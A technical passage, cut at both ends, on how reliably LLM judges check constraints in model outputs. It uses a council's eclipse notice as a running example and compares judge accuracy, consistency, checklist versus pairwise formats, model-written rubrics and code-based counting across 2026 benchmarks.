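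The program's weakness shows in its macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally. Its F1 is 0.92 on "yes" and zero on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is only 0.31.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdicts that varied over five runs | Changed when the prompt was rearranged | Changed when the response was reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
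| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Program that always prints "yes" | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
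| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest macro-F1 even though it is less accurate than the program, because it does better on the two rare labels. A third of macro-F1 depends on 33 "partial" labels, so a few verdicts can change it noticeably, and small differences in macro-F1 between judges mean little.

Judges did worst on those partial cases, and most answered "yes" to a partially met constraint more often than "partial". Suppose the council asks for the opening times of both viewing sites and the notice gives them for only one. A judge with this tendency would pass the notice, which is a false pass if the council needs every constraint met.

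Raw counts show the imbalance between wrong passes and wrong failures more directly than F1 does. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts for its benchmark, which asks models to write documents whose sections each have their own constraints. People labelled 305 verdicts and found 227 constraints met and 78 violated. The best judge tested, Gemma 4 31B, wrongly failed 6 of the 227 met constraints (3%) and wrongly passed 45 of the 78 violated ones (58%).

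In that test, the judge saw only the text that the constraint applied to and a one-line description of the section. When it saw the full request and the whole document, it passed 68 of the 78 violations (87%). Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the judge mostly fails to find the relevant passage. That is plausible, but the full request also contained all the other constraints, so the length of the document may not be the only cause.

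Some judges err in the other direction, by failing constraints that were met. On the same short passages, the older Qwen2.5-32B passed 37% of the violations and failed 42% of the met constraints. The researchers chose the sample partly based on that model's verdicts, so its error rates in ordinary use could be quite different. The judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, and a 4 counted as a pass. Requiring a 5 would remove some of Gemma's false passes but add false fails. Goldstein and colleagues note that they had not tuned this threshold against human labels.

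### Verdicts that change

A judge can give different verdicts on the same output. Lee, Koh and colleagues ran each judge five times on every item with random sampling. Llama 3.2 3B gave at least two different verdicts on 35% of the constraints, compared with 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning and 14% with it. Reasoning improved macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but made three of them less consistent from run to run.

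They then switched off the random sampling and reordered the constraints, changed the list format or moved parts of the prompt around. This changed 3% to 11% of verdicts, depending on the judge. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figure was 28% if replies that a program could not read counted as changes. Paraphrasing or reordering the response changed 4% to 8% of verdicts, even though people had confirmed that these edits left every label the same.

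The figures for repeated runs look larger than those for rearranged prompts partly because five runs offer more chances to differ than two. Lee, Koh and colleagues also report how often a given pair of runs disagrees. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, two runs of the same prompt gave different verdicts on 2.5% of constraints, while rearranging the prompt changed the verdict on 6.2%. Rearranging the prompt had the larger effect in six of the nine configurations of proprietary models. A developer who measures consistency by running one prompt repeatedly will often underestimate how much the verdicts depend on the prompt's layout. If each verdict had an independent 6.2% chance of changing, at least one verdict would change on 27% of notices with five constraints.

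When rearranging the prompt or rewording the response changed whether a verdict was correct, it usually corrected errors about as often as it introduced them. Such changes will mostly cancel out in a pass rate over thousands of outputs, but they still matter to someone deciding whether to print one notice. Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a program that always prints "yes" is perfectly consistent.

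A majority vote over several runs removes some of the variation. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tried this with six judges on long outputs from research and coding agents. Voting raised balanced accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 3.6 points lower on coding tasks with nine votes than with one. On about a fifth of those items it was wrong more often than not, so adding votes made the wrong verdict more likely to win.

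Telling the judge to be strict is no more dependable. On the coding tasks, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered the stronger Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The tests used only a fifth of the items, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but a prompt that helps one judge can clearly harm another.

### Items that judges dispute

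Human labels take a lot of time to produce. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work for 2,458 verdicts. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead used models to produce the labels and had people check a sample.

The researchers began with 20,685 constraints from existing benchmarks and responses from nine open models. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) each assessed all the constraints in a checklist at once. The researchers discarded any constraint on which all four agreed. The judges then assessed each remaining constraint separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the constraint went into the easy subset, with the shared verdict as its label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and each gave a verdict. Constraints on which these two models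 agreed formed the hard subset, and the researchers discarded the rest.

This left 2,034 easy items and 1,452 hard ones, together 17% of the original constraints. The judges had initially disagreed even on the easy items, so RubricEval scores probably understate a judge's accuracy in ordinary use.

GPT-4o, which many earlier benchmarks had used as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy items and 56.0% on the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-235B fell from 89.9% to 63.9%, and gpt-oss-120b from 89.6% to 75.9%. The highest scores on the hard items were 84.8% for o3 and 83.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

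o3's score may be inflated because o3 helped to make the labels. The hard set includes only items on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict, and that verdict became the label. o3 tends to repeat its verdict when it judges an item again, and it is marked correct even when both models were wrong. Helping to make the labels didn't guarantee a high score, since a version of DeepSeek-R1 reached only 73.6%. On a separate set of disputed items labelled by people, o3 was right 79.9% of the time, 4.9 points below its score on the hard set. The difference is in the expected direction, but it doesn't measure o3's advantage because the two sets contain different items.

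The four original judges have the opposite problem. They disagreed on every hard item, so at least one of them was wrong on each, and their average accuracy on these items in that round could not have exceeded 75%. GPT-4.1's 63.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55.7% are therefore poor evidence that these models are worse judges than o3. GPT-4o was not one of the four, so this does not explain its low score.

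Errors in the labels also limit what the hard subset can measure. People agreed with the models' labels on 85.0% of 160 items sampled from both subsets. In an earlier trial on disputed items, when two arbitrating models agreed on a verdict, it matched the human label 85.4% of the time. If about 15% of the hard labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score about 85%. o3 and Gemini 3 Pro already score near that level, so the hard subset can't show whether a newer judge is better.

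### The hardest constraints

Wen and colleagues sorted the constraints in IF-RewardBench into seven categories and compared judges by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between a judge's yes/no verdicts and the labels. It is less sensitive than accuracy to the share of constraints met. Judges did best on numbers and format. They did worst on style and on "situation" constraints, which require understanding social context, and in these two categories they were also furthest behind people.

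Judges also made more mistakes on chains of tasks and on selections than on single constraints and constraints joined by "and". In a selection, a constraint applies only if a condition holds, so a judge has to check the condition first. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that most judges got their lowest macro-F1 on instructions that contain structures such as chains and selections.

Only some judges are relatively good at counting. GPT-4o was right 68.7% of the time on limits to quantity, while the reasoning model o3-mini was right 88.6% of the time. The gap was wider on requirements about order, where GPT-4o scored 61.3% and o3-mini scored 89.3%. Both scored 79.0% on tone. Reasoning probably helps a judge count items or follow a sequence, but it may do little to help it judge whether a sentence sounds friendly. Other differences between the two models may also contribute to these results.

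*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 1,000 constraints. Judges without code had a kappa below 0.50 on length constraints and a false-positive rate above 18%. On constraints about meaning, kappa was between 0.72 and 0.85.

Results for format differ between benchmarks. In RubricEval, all four judges that Pan and colleagues analysed did slightly worse on format than on other constraints about the form of a response. This may be due to how they selected items. A missing heading is easy for every judge to detect, so the first round would have discarded it and kept only the awkward cases. All four judges also scored below their own style average on constraints about keeping to a role or persona, which fits the results for "situation" in IF-RewardBench.

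Judging also becomes harder as the models writing the outputs improve. Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked responses from stronger models less accurately, probably because those responses differ less and have fewer obvious faults. Judges were also less accurate on instructions with more constraints and in conversations of four or more turns. The responses in *MCJudgeBench* came from a model with only four billion parameters, so judges may miss a larger share of the violations in a leading model's responses.

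### Results with newer judges

The best judges did better in tests with later models. In spring 2026, Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges on research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a word) and on records of coding agents' work averaging 49,400 tokens. Each judge saw one constraint at a time. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, while the human annotators averaged 94.5%. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%, while the annotators averaged 90.5%.

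The comparison favours the human labellers, because they helped set the labels. Two groups labelled every item, and when they agreed, as they did on 90.4% of items, their shared verdict became the label. The models had no influence on the labels, so matching the human score is a strong result. However, it applies only to clear constraints and to judges with reasoning set to high or maximum.

Even these judges made both kinds of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted partial compliance with a constraint that limited a report to information from 2019 to 2023. It passed the report because the stated period fitted, and missed older evidence in the text. Claude Opus 4.7 added a requirement. It failed an answer that described a suitable filter for finding copied code, because the answer had not explicitly called the filter a necessary measure.

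The kind of error a judge tends to make depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was strict on reports and lenient on coding. Missing violations is the more common failure across these tests, but a developer can't assume it will be the main one for a particular judge and task.

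The strongest three judges also made fairly different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude that failures depend more on the judge than on the item. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The judges therefore share more errors than chance would produce, as Kohli found for other tasks.

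Two reports from the second half of 2026 also give high figures. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), an August test of shopping agents, compared model judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 700 pass/fail decisions. Gemini agreed with people 97.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 97.3% and Kimi 97.0%. The researchers claim validity only for their own benchmark, and agreement alone is weak evidence of how many failures a judge catches. If 10% of the 700 decisions were failures, a judge could miss 30% of them and still reach 97% agreement.

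*Rubricon* (October 2026) compared four judges with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts and chose GPT-5 mini as the best. Across eight runs, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.94. That is much more consistent than most of the judges in MCJudgeBench, though consistency does not show that a judge is right. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (October 2026) uses Claude 5.5 models as judges and reports the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail, rather than accuracy. Developers need these two rates for the corrections described earlier.

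The scores from early 2026 are thus already out of date as estimates of what the best judges can do. They are still relevant to the many systems that use a small or older model because it is cheap. *LIFT*, which appeared in October 2026, used the judge that missed 58% of violations for both scoring and training.

### Unclear constraints and wrong labels

All of these tests favour constraints that have a clear answer. Wen and colleagues removed ambiguous instructions, and Pan and colleagues discarded items on which their two final models disagreed. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their constraints as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date or source to check it against. Real requests contain many constraints like this. Such filtering would probably keep the council's "polite tone" constraint only for notices that were plainly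 polite or plainly rude, so the published error rates are little guide to how often evaluators misjudge a notice that is merely curt.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested the effect of rewriting vague constraints on five judges, using three datasets with human labels. A model, Claude Opus 5.5, clarified the rubrics without seeing the labels. The judges then agreed with one another more often, but they did not agree more with people. A model can replace "polite" with a precise rule that every judge applies in the same way, even if it isn't what the council meant, so someone who knows what the council wants has to choose the rule.

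Wrong labels distort the results for violations most, because violations are rare. In MCJudgeBench, 98 constraints are labelled "no" or "partial" and 555 are labelled "yes". Suppose 11 of the constraints labelled "yes" (2%) are really violated. A judge that made no errors would report 109 violations, and 11 of them would count as false alarms. Its measured precision on violations would be only 90%, while its measured recall on met constraints would still be 98%.

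Researchers can find some of these mistakes with little work by rechecking the items where a good judge and the label disagree. This corrects only the errors that lower the judge's score. If the annotators and the judge both overlooked the same wrong date in a notice, their verdicts agree and researchers won't recheck the item. To catch errors like this, they would also have to recheck a random sample of the agreed verdicts, using an almanac to check the dates.

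## One overall score compared with one verdict per requirement

An LLM judge can assess eight eclipse notices in four main ways. It can give each notice one overall score, or compare the notices two at a time and choose the better of each pair. It can also give a verdict on each constraint, either by marking the whole checklist in one call to the model or by taking one constraint per call. These formats need different numbers of calls:

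| Format | Calls for $m$ outputs with $n$ constraints each | Eight notices, five constraints |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per output | $m$ | 8 |
| Preference between every two outputs | $m(m-1)/2$ | 28 |
| Whole checklist in one call | $m$ | 8 |
| One call per constraint | $mn$ | 40 |

If a model writes the checklist, both checklist formats need one extra call, which can cover all eight notices. *Rubricon* runs its judge three times on every criterion, which would take 120 calls for these notices. Each call contains only the response and one criterion, not the original request, so every criterion has to make sense by itself. "Does the notice have the required length?" would not work, because the call doesn't include the length the council required.

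With one call per constraint, the judge processes the whole output again each time. This adds few tokens for a 150-word notice. But the coding agent records in Peng and colleagues' test averaged 49,400 tokens, and five calls on a record of that length would mean processing about 247,000 tokens.

### Separate verdicts and pairwise preferences

In IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues had the same judges rank the same responses in two ways. In the checklist format, the judge marked every item of a human-corrected checklist in one call, and a response's score was the share of items met. In the pairwise format, the judge compared every pair of responses without a checklist, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking with Elo, which rates chess players from their wins and losses. The table gives each format's rank correlation with human labels, for all instructions and for single requests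 with no earlier conversation or system prompt.

| Judge | All: checklist | All: pairwise | Single requests: checklist | Single requests: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.359 | 0.397 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 | 0.202 | 0.098 |

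All twelve models that did both tasks ranked responses better with the checklist. But on single requests, three of the five judges in the table did no better with it. The checklist seems to help strong judges mainly when the constraints are scattered over a long conversation or a system prompt, where a judge without a list has to find them first.

Conflicting instructions account for part of the difference. About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts come from a benchmark in which the user often asks for something the system prompt forbids. The system prompt has priority, but most judges preferred responses that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6's pairwise rankings on these instructions correlated at −0.568 with the labels. A checklist settles the priority in advance. Without these instructions, GLM-4.6's pairwise score on system prompts would rise from 0.19 to about 0.38, close to its checklist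 score of 0.41 on the full set.

The labels also slightly favour the checklist format, because the reference ranking is built from per-constraint verdicts. One response ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one.

Wen and colleagues gave a list of what to look for only to the judge with separate verdicts, so their comparison changed two things at once. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge the list in both formats. Three judges scored 16 models on 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, either with one mark out of ten after reading the list or with a yes/no verdict on each item. With overall marks, the two judges that differed most placed only 7 of the 16 models at the same rank. With yes/no verdicts, they agreed on the rank of 14 models, and of all 16 after the researchers removed about a third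 of the items.

This is agreement between judges, which a shared rubric can produce even if the rubric is bad. The improvement is also smaller than it sounds, because the judges' rankings already had an average correlation of 0.986 when they gave overall marks. The last step, from 14 to 16, is partly circular because the researchers used the same judges' verdicts on the same models to choose which items to remove. The removed items included some that the two top-scoring models failed and the lowest-scoring one passed.

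### The whole checklist or one constraint at a time

Pan and colleagues compared the two checklist formats on part of RubricEval. They also varied whether the judge had to write its reasons before the verdict. The figures show balanced accuracy.

| Format | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One constraint per call, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
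| One constraint per call, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Both changes helped, but Pan and colleagues' benchmark, RubricEval, exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. It contains only constraints that four judges disagreed on when marking whole checklists, which puts whole-checklist marking at a disadvantage. GPT-4.1 also helped set the easy subset's labels by judging one constraint at a time, so its 95.7% on that subset in the same format largely reflects agreement with its own judgments. Qwen2.5-32B, which did not help set the labels, gained less from separate calls (7.5 points, compared with 11.7 for GPT-4.1).

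A second comparison avoids this selection. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models in both formats on 5,335 constraints from four datasets, with labels from people or code. Each score below is the average of the F1 for met constraints and the F1 for violated ones.

| Judge | Reasoning model | One constraint per call | Whole checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.857 | 0.855 |
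| o4-mini | Yes | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.794 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| GLM-4-32B | No | 0.694 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 0.668 | 0.641 |

Three of the four reasoning models did better with the whole checklist, and the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, did about equally well in both formats. The other four models did worse with the whole checklist. GPT-4.1's F1 on met constraints hardly changed between formats, but on one dataset its F1 on violations fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Pan and colleagues tested only models without built-in reasoning, so the two studies don't conflict.

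Wen and colleagues suggest that reasoning models benefit from seeing how the constraints relate to one another. A reasoning model may also go through the list item by item before it answers, and so get most of the benefit of separate calls in a single call. IF-RewardBench reports a result consistent with this. When the researchers switched off GLM-4.6's reasoning, its rank correlation with the checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284, while its pairwise score fell only from 0.270 to 0.253.

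Majority voting is another way to use extra calls. With five votes per checklist, GLM-4.6's correlation rose from 0.422 to 0.484, and with seven votes per pair, its pairwise score rose from 0.270 to 0.304. Nine votes were slightly worse in both cases. Ranking eight responses with seven votes per pair takes 196 calls and gives a worse ranking than a checklist without voting, which takes eight calls.

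The format also affects how much a benchmark score depends on the choice of judge. Pan and colleagues had three judges mark the same set of responses from one small model. When the judges marked a whole checklist at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 found 55% of the constraints met and GPT-4o found 80%. When they took one constraint at a time and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. That 12-point difference is still larger than the gap between many competing models.

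A criterion can lose some of its meaning when a judge evaluates it alone. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) took responses that met every criterion in an expert-written rubric and edited them to break exactly one. Judges then checked each criterion separately. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged only the broken criterion in 27% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 34%. When each criterion came with its broader headings, the figures rose to 31% and 37%. Some of the remaining failures may come from the edits, since breaking one criterion can easily affect a related one.

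Qian and colleagues also had the judge screen the headings first and skip the criteria under any heading that looked fine. If the judge missed a problem at this stage, it never checked the criteria under that heading. For responses with violations under several headings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate fell from 24% to 16%.

### A small model that checks every constraint in one pass

Large reasoning models take a lot of compute to use as judges, especially for training, which can require verdicts on hundreds of thousands of outputs. Wen and colleagues therefore trained IF-Critic, a 14-billion-parameter model that reads a request, a response and a checklist, then writes an explanation and a verdict for every constraint in one call. A second model of the same size writes the checklist.

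The training data started with 55,000 instructions and two responses to each. DeepSeek-R1 wrote five critiques of every response, and the researchers filtered them in four steps:

1. Two other models checked each explanation and whether the verdict followed from it. This removed 11.3% of the data.
2. For length constraints, a model extracted the relevant part of the response, a program measured it, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique.
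3. The majority of the remaining verdicts became the label. The researchers dropped a constraint if the majority was below 75%.
4. From the explanations that supported the label, they kept the one most similar to the others.

People checked 353 of the resulting verdicts and found 96% of them correct.

The researchers first trained IF-Critic to imitate these critiques. They then had it write ten critiques of each response in another set and selected critiques with at least one wrong verdict. They made a corrected copy of each by replacing only the wrong parts, mostly with explanations from IF-Critic's other attempts, and trained the model to prefer the copy. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the training concentrated on the mistakes. A version trained on one constraint at a time scored 1.7 to 3.6 points lower on each of the four datasets, so this small model did better with the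 whole checklist at once after being trained for that format.

The finished IF-Critic model had an average F1 of 0.866, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 0.857 and o4-mini's 0.849 in their better formats. That lead depends on one dataset, for which the team used instructions from its own collection and checklists from its own generator. On the other three datasets, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.871 with one constraint per call and 0.865 with the whole checklist, while IF-Critic averaged 0.865. Matching a leading model of late 2025 is still a good result for a model of this size.

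Scoring outputs to train other models took about 13 times as long with QwQ-32B as with IF-Critic. In a second kind of training, where each step also includes generating the outputs, a step took about three times as long with QwQ-32B. The single pass explains only part of the difference, because QwQ-32B also has more than twice as many parameters and reasons at length before it answers.

Reward models that give a single score are even cheaper to run, but they did badly on these tasks. None of those tested in IF-RewardBench had a rank correlation above 0.133. In a test by the IF-Critic team, one response in each pair met every constraint and the other did not. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 rated the compliant response higher in 57% to 71% of pairs, depending on the dataset, while IF-Critic did so in 88% to 98%. The researchers left out pairs that IF-Critic scored as ties, which inflates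 its result, because each tie was a mistake.

### Finer overall scores

A judge can also give a more informative overall score without a checklist of constraints. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose a judge rates two notices out of five. For the first, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 5 and 0.4 to a score of 4. For the second, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A judge that prints only the most likely score would give both notices a 5. The weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second notice ranks higher.

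The full method averages these expected scores over several criteria and repetitions:

$$E_{c,k} = \sum_{g} s_g\, P_{c,k}(g), \qquad R = \frac{E_{1,1} + E_{1,2} + \dots + E_{C,K}}{C \times K}$$

$P_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability that the model assigns to score level $g$ when it applies criterion $c$ for the $k$-th time, and $s_g$ is that level's numerical value. $E_{c,k}$ is the resulting expected score, and $R$ is its average over all $C$ criteria and $K$ repetitions.

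Kwok and colleagues tested each part on records of agents doing command-line tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one. Using 20 score levels in the calculation raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and 16 repetitions raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. They also split correctness into three criteria: whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging the three scores gave 78.3%.

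Much of the improvement comes from breaking ties, which an ordinary judge produced in 27% of comparisons. In one example, Kwok and colleagues ran the judge 100 times on a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. The ordinary judge tied them 88 times and scored the correct one higher 12 times. With expected scores on a 20-point scale, it scored the correct one higher 77 times and the incorrect one higher 23 times. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities did contain information. But the method also replaced some ties with wrong answers.

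The full method requires a lot of computation because each comparison takes 24 evaluations, eight for each of three criteria. To reduce the number of comparisons, Kwok and colleagues first compare each output with two others, then compare every output with a few early leaders. For 20 outputs and three leaders, this reduces the comparisons from 190 to 74, which still require 1,776 evaluations. Checking 20 notices against five constraints, with one constraint per call, takes 100 evaluations.

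On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, the method chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. The method suits tasks where the developer only needs the best attempt. It is less useful to the council, which can't tell from a score of 17.9 instead of 18.2 whether the date is wrong.

### How good model-written checklists are

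Checking constraints separately works only if the checklist is right. Experts wrote the questions in InFoBench, but writing them by hand is too slow when new requests arrive constantly. Two early systems, TICK and CheckEval, use a model to write the questions. TICK turns each request into yes/no questions, while CheckEval develops broad criteria chosen by people into detailed questions.

Models are now good at extracting explicit constraints from a request. When people inspected 1,000 checklists from IF-Critic's generator, 99.3% of the individual constraints and 97.5% of the whole checklists were correct.

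Models do much worse when they have to decide what else matters. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference, chosen to be hard to judge. In some pairs, for example, the worse response was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the responses, and included requirements that the request only implied. Judges then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the experts' rubric.

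| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge did better when it wrote its own rubric, but the three strongest gained only about two or three points. The experts' rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. Some judges scored below 50% without a rubric because the pairs were chosen to mislead them.

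Zhang and colleagues matched the criteria from five rubric-writing systems against experts' criteria. The systems recovered between 26% (TICK) and 54% (CheckEval) of the experts' criteria. CheckEval may have recovered the most because it uses broad human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. The researchers call these hallucinations, but some may be sensible criteria that the experts left out.

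Generating more criteria did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and having a model revise its rubric made almost no difference. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two of the experts' criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

A bad checklist can also reverse a verdict. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed a rate of 3% over the one that asked.

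The difference between model and expert rubrics was much smaller for instruction-following requests, which made up about 9% of the pairs. With the same rubric-writing method, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.2% on these requests using its own rubrics and 85.5% using the experts'. On safety requests, it scored 25.3% and 91.3%. A model can copy stated constraints into its rubric, but a safety request rarely mentions that the right answer might be a refusal.

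The eclipse notice could raise the same difficulty. The council didn't ask for a warning about eye damage, so a checklist of its stated constraints shouldn't include one. A person choosing between two notices might still prefer the one with the warning. Before using a model-written checklist, a developer has to decide whether it should test for the stated constraints or for what people are likely to prefer.

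### When a checklist does not help

Qian and colleagues had a judge choose the better response with and without a checklist written from the request alone. The checklist lowered accuracy on three benchmarks and raised it on three others.

| Benchmark | Direct choice | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% |
| RM-Bench Chat | 61.2% | 60.5% |
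| RewardBench 2 Focus | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise-IF | 52.9% | 56.3% |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 58.1% | 64.5% |

Two of these differences are under a point and mean little. The others suggest when a checklist is useful. It helped on Precise-IF, which tests exact compliance with instructions, and on conversations that were hard to judge directly. It hurt on ordinary conversations, where the judge was already right 87% of the time and extra criteria could distract it. JudgeBench contains many reasoning problems, where a checklist written from the request can add little beyond "Is the answer correct?"

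Qian and colleagues' method builds the checklist in stages and tests draft criteria on six sample responses. It beat the direct choice on all six benchmarks, although the simple checklist did slightly better on Precise-IF. Weighting the criteria by importance made little difference. In a separate test with fixed criteria and verdicts, a more elaborate weighting scheme produced accuracy changes ranging from −1.0 to +0.3 points.

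A judge can make mistakes even with a correct checklist. In one RubricBench case, a response had to name a real American professional quarterback and use screenplay format. The judge correctly identified that both responses failed the first requirement, then chose the one that met more requirements overall. If every requirement is compulsory, both responses should fail, so having a program combine the verdicts is safer than having the judge weigh them.

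Checklists are also a poor way to choose between outputs that all comply. When the IF-RewardBench judges each picked the best of eight responses to new requests, eight of the twelve judges chose better with pairwise comparisons than with checklists. GPT-5 mini's picks met 85.7% of their constraints with comparisons and 83.8% with checklists. Ties are a likely reason. A judge that misses a violation may give several responses full marks on a checklist, leaving them tied, but a direct comparison may still favour the better one. The council could use the checklist to reject notices that break a constraint, then compare the rest in pairs.

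## Experiments with evaluators that write and run code

An evaluator with a correct checklist can still miscount the words in the eclipse notice. One remedy is to let it write a short program and run it on the text. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this removed most counting errors when a capable model wrote the programs, but some weaker models did worse with code than by reading.

### Why models miscount when they read

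Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, using a list of letter sequences that are common in ordinary writing, and turns each token into a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses this to explain why models, until recently, couldn't say how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry". The model received numbers for a few chunks of the word, and those numbers don't show which letters each chunk contains.

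Tokenization only partly explains why models miscount. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy in counting letters depends strongly on how many there are, and less on how the word splits into tokens. Tokenization also seems to be only part of the explanation for errors in counting list items. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model was 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate on lists of random strings than on the comparison lists, although each random string took about four times as many tokens.

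Some models seem to default to particular answers when counting. When a list had eleven items of several words each, one Qwen model answered "12" in 85% of cases. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models counted letters with accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found a mismatch between models' internal representations and their outputs on a simple counting task, so a model may represent the right count internally and still answer incorrectly.

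*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a judge miscounting when it works without code. The prompt asked for a letter to a friend, entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. Qwen3-8B compared two candidates by reading them. It counted one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. Its subtotals for the first letter add up to 26, but it gave a total of 23. It then counted 20 in the second letter and preferred that letter on the grounds that it had more.

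A judge trained to use code wrote a few lines of Python for the same pair. The code counted 58 and 60, then compared each text with an upper-case copy and found lower-case characters in the second letter. The program got this right because it works on the characters themselves. It goes through the text and adds one at each match, so a long text is no harder than a short one.

### A code check for the eclipse notice

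This Python function checks three of the council's five constraints:

```python
import re

def check(notice):
    words = re.findall(r"\w+(?:[-'’]\w+)*", notice)
    bullets = re.findall(r"^\s*[*•-]\s", notice, re.MULTILINE)
    banned = re.search(r"\bfree\b", notice, re.IGNORECASE)
    return {
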